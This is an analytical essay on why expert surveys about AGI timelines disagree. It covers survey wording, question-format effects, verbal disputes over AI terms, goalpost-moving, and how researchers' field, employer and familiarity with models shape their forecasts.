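AAAI's survey also asked about AGI, but it asked how AGI might be reached rather than when, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield it. The panel behind the survey worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as reasoning models were spreading, so some respondents may have counted these models among current approaches and others not. Someone with a demanding definition of AGI could also give the same answer as someone with an easy definition and a low opinion of language models.

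AAAI's figure was 76%, while 52.4% told Cybernews that a breakthrough is needed. This drop does not show that researchers have changed their minds. The two surveys used different samples, and Cybernews let respondents answer that current methods "might" be enough.

### The effect of question format

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts measured one effect of question format. Half of the participants received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by each. The others received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. A person with a settled forecast should give matching answers to both versions. But for machines that do every task better than people, the first group's forecast reached 50% at 34 years and the second group's at 17.

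Both groups were asked about the same milestone, and the versions were assigned at random. The 17-year difference therefore comes from the format, not from the definition of AGI.

The 69-year gap between the milestones for tasks and occupations is harder to explain. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the milestone for occupations should not come later. Both questions were about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

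Some of the gap may come from people taking "task" to mean a short piece of work and leaving out whatever connects those pieces into a job, such as deciding what to do next. The questions also differed in format. Before answering the one on full automation, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of difficult cases. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

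Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, which was still 56 years in the next round. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking about tasks and occupations in exactly the same format, without the warm-up questions.

A Forecasting Research Institute report at first stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched this scenario. The institute later corrected the wording, as the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* notes. An expert who felt certain how capable AI will be in 2030 could still answer 23%, because she might expect the panel to disagree about whether to call that "rapid".

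### When the word matters

Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that when people call a dispute merely verbal, they usually mean that the two sides should stop arguing. This is often good advice, but Chalmers lists exceptions. Whether an act was murder may be partly a question about what "murder" means, but a prison sentence can depend on the answer. Disputes about the wording of a contract, or about words such as "torture" that carry a moral judgement, can also have serious consequences.

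In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued that two people can mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree, because they may be disagreeing about how to use the word. One of their examples is an argument about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Both sides know how fast the horse ran but disagree about whether horses deserve the recognition that athletes get.

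Musk and LeCun's exchange about superintelligence was partly an argument about how to use the word. People who use it for a system that proves a famous conjecture may expect the system to do more than it can, while people who reserve it for systems that can do everything may pay too little attention to one that is dangerous in a single field. Banning the word would clarify the facts, but the two sides would still have to argue about which use is better.

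Money and rules can also depend on the label. Valuable rights once depended on it under the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the working definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations, regulation and public research priorities. These stakes are a reason to ask who wrote a definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may change it. A company's interest in the verdict doesn't make its definition wrong, but it is a reason for concern, as it would be if a firm wrote the safety standard that regulates it.

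Lawmakers can avoid having to define AGI by choosing a condition that is easier to check. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though this is a crude measure of danger.

Some disputes over words may never end. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". People use these words to praise as well as to describe. Each concept has several parts, which people rank differently, and it can change unexpectedly as circumstances do. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie thought such disputes could be reasonable even though no argument would settle them.

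According to Aguilera Briones, "intelligence" has several of these features, so more evidence about capabilities may not end the dispute over AGI. The concept less clearly meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides appeal to the same original example. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to people. Even if the general argument never ends, a group that needs a definition can agree on one, as astronomers did when they voted on what counts as a planet in 2006.

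Labels can also mislead the people who choose them. McDermott, who complained about the loop named "UNDERSTAND", called such labels "wishful mnemonics". He advised programmers to rename such a loop "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. This is close to Chalmers's test. Another of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program that could solve puzzles, far less than its name suggested.

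Researchers could test today's terms in the same way, for instance by calling a model's chain of thought "intermediate text" and checking which claims about it they can still defend. They should test critics' labels too, because calling a model a "stochastic parrot" assumes a conclusion about how it works, just as calling it a "reasoning model" does.

### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of AI complain that critics dismiss each test once a machine has passed it. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people concluded instead that chess doesn't require general intelligence. They were right, because Deep Blue could do almost nothing else, and critics can be right to dismiss other tests for the same reason.

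This reply is fair if critics have evidence that narrow systems can pass the test, such as a shortcut or leaked answers, but not if they merely dislike the result. Suppose 10% of the systems taking a test are generally intelligent, and 90% of these pass, compared with 5% of the others. A system that passes then has a 67% chance of being generally intelligent. If researchers discover that half of the others can pass too, the chance falls to 17%.

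The fairest way to avoid being accused of moving the goalposts is to state a test's limits before any system passes it. ARC Prize did this for ARC-AGI-3, and Marcus and Brundage fixed their ten tasks three years before the deadline.

Supporters can also lower the standard for AGI. Jensen Huang's standard of a $1 billion company is much easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, because one lucky product might be enough.

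Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute compares progress towards AGI to driving towards a region with vague borders. The passengers may argue about whether they have arrived, and there may be no right answer, but they can still agree on how far they have come and whether they are still moving. If the car is fast and the border zone is narrow, the argument hardly matters, because they will soon be well inside the region wherever the border is drawn.

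Forecasts differ on how much time separates the milestones that might count as AGI. Metaculus's two milestones are about four years apart, while AI Impacts' two are more than fifty years apart. Treating the dispute as one about where AGI begins also assumes that current methods can get there, which LeCun denies for language models. It also assumes that systems progress along a single scale, but Hendrycks's profile shows uneven gains across abilities.

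### Discipline, employer and familiarity

People who answer the same question still disagree widely, and neither wording nor question format explains why. Their field of research may be one reason. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, a view that few people at OpenAI or Anthropic seem to share. Only 37.4% required guaranteed correctness, and in response the chapter on reasoning suggested that the field should better communicate the successes of formal methods. Kambhampati, one of the chapter's three chairs, has a background in planning algorithms.

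But forecasts suggest that discipline matters less than one might think. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two, although the new venues included AAAI's own conference. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* (2026) describes a study of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, in which all three groups expected significant progress. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days. Even in that scenario, they expected US labour force participation to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3%.

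Forecasts also seem to vary with where researchers studied. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Both groups answered the same questions, but the survey doesn't show why their forecasts differed.

The gap between employees of an AI company and the US public is much larger. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at their own company, Anthropic. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

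Employees of AI companies may be optimistic because they profit from AI, because they see better models sooner, or because people who expect rapid progress choose to work there. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Both groups use AI, so that can't explain the whole gap. But their work also differs, and programmers with the latest models may really save more time than office workers with older ones.

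The survey shows a strong link between working at Anthropic and high expectations, but not how much of it comes from self-interest and how much from experience. To separate these causes, researchers could give people outside the companies several months with the latest models and see how far their forecasts move towards those of the staff. They could also compare programmers at Anthropic with programmers elsewhere who use the same models just as much.

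The best evidence that familiarity with AI systems changes researchers' minds comes from AI Impacts' surveys, which repeatedly asked when machines would do every task better than people. Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which researchers gave this an even chance moved only from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047. The definition had stayed the same, so researchers had probably changed their expectations about the technology. The timing suggests that the new models were the reason, although respondents could also have been reacting to news coverage or to each other.

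The December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey is too old to show how researchers have reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026. It also probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The researchers most familiar with the latest models are therefore among the least likely to appear in it.
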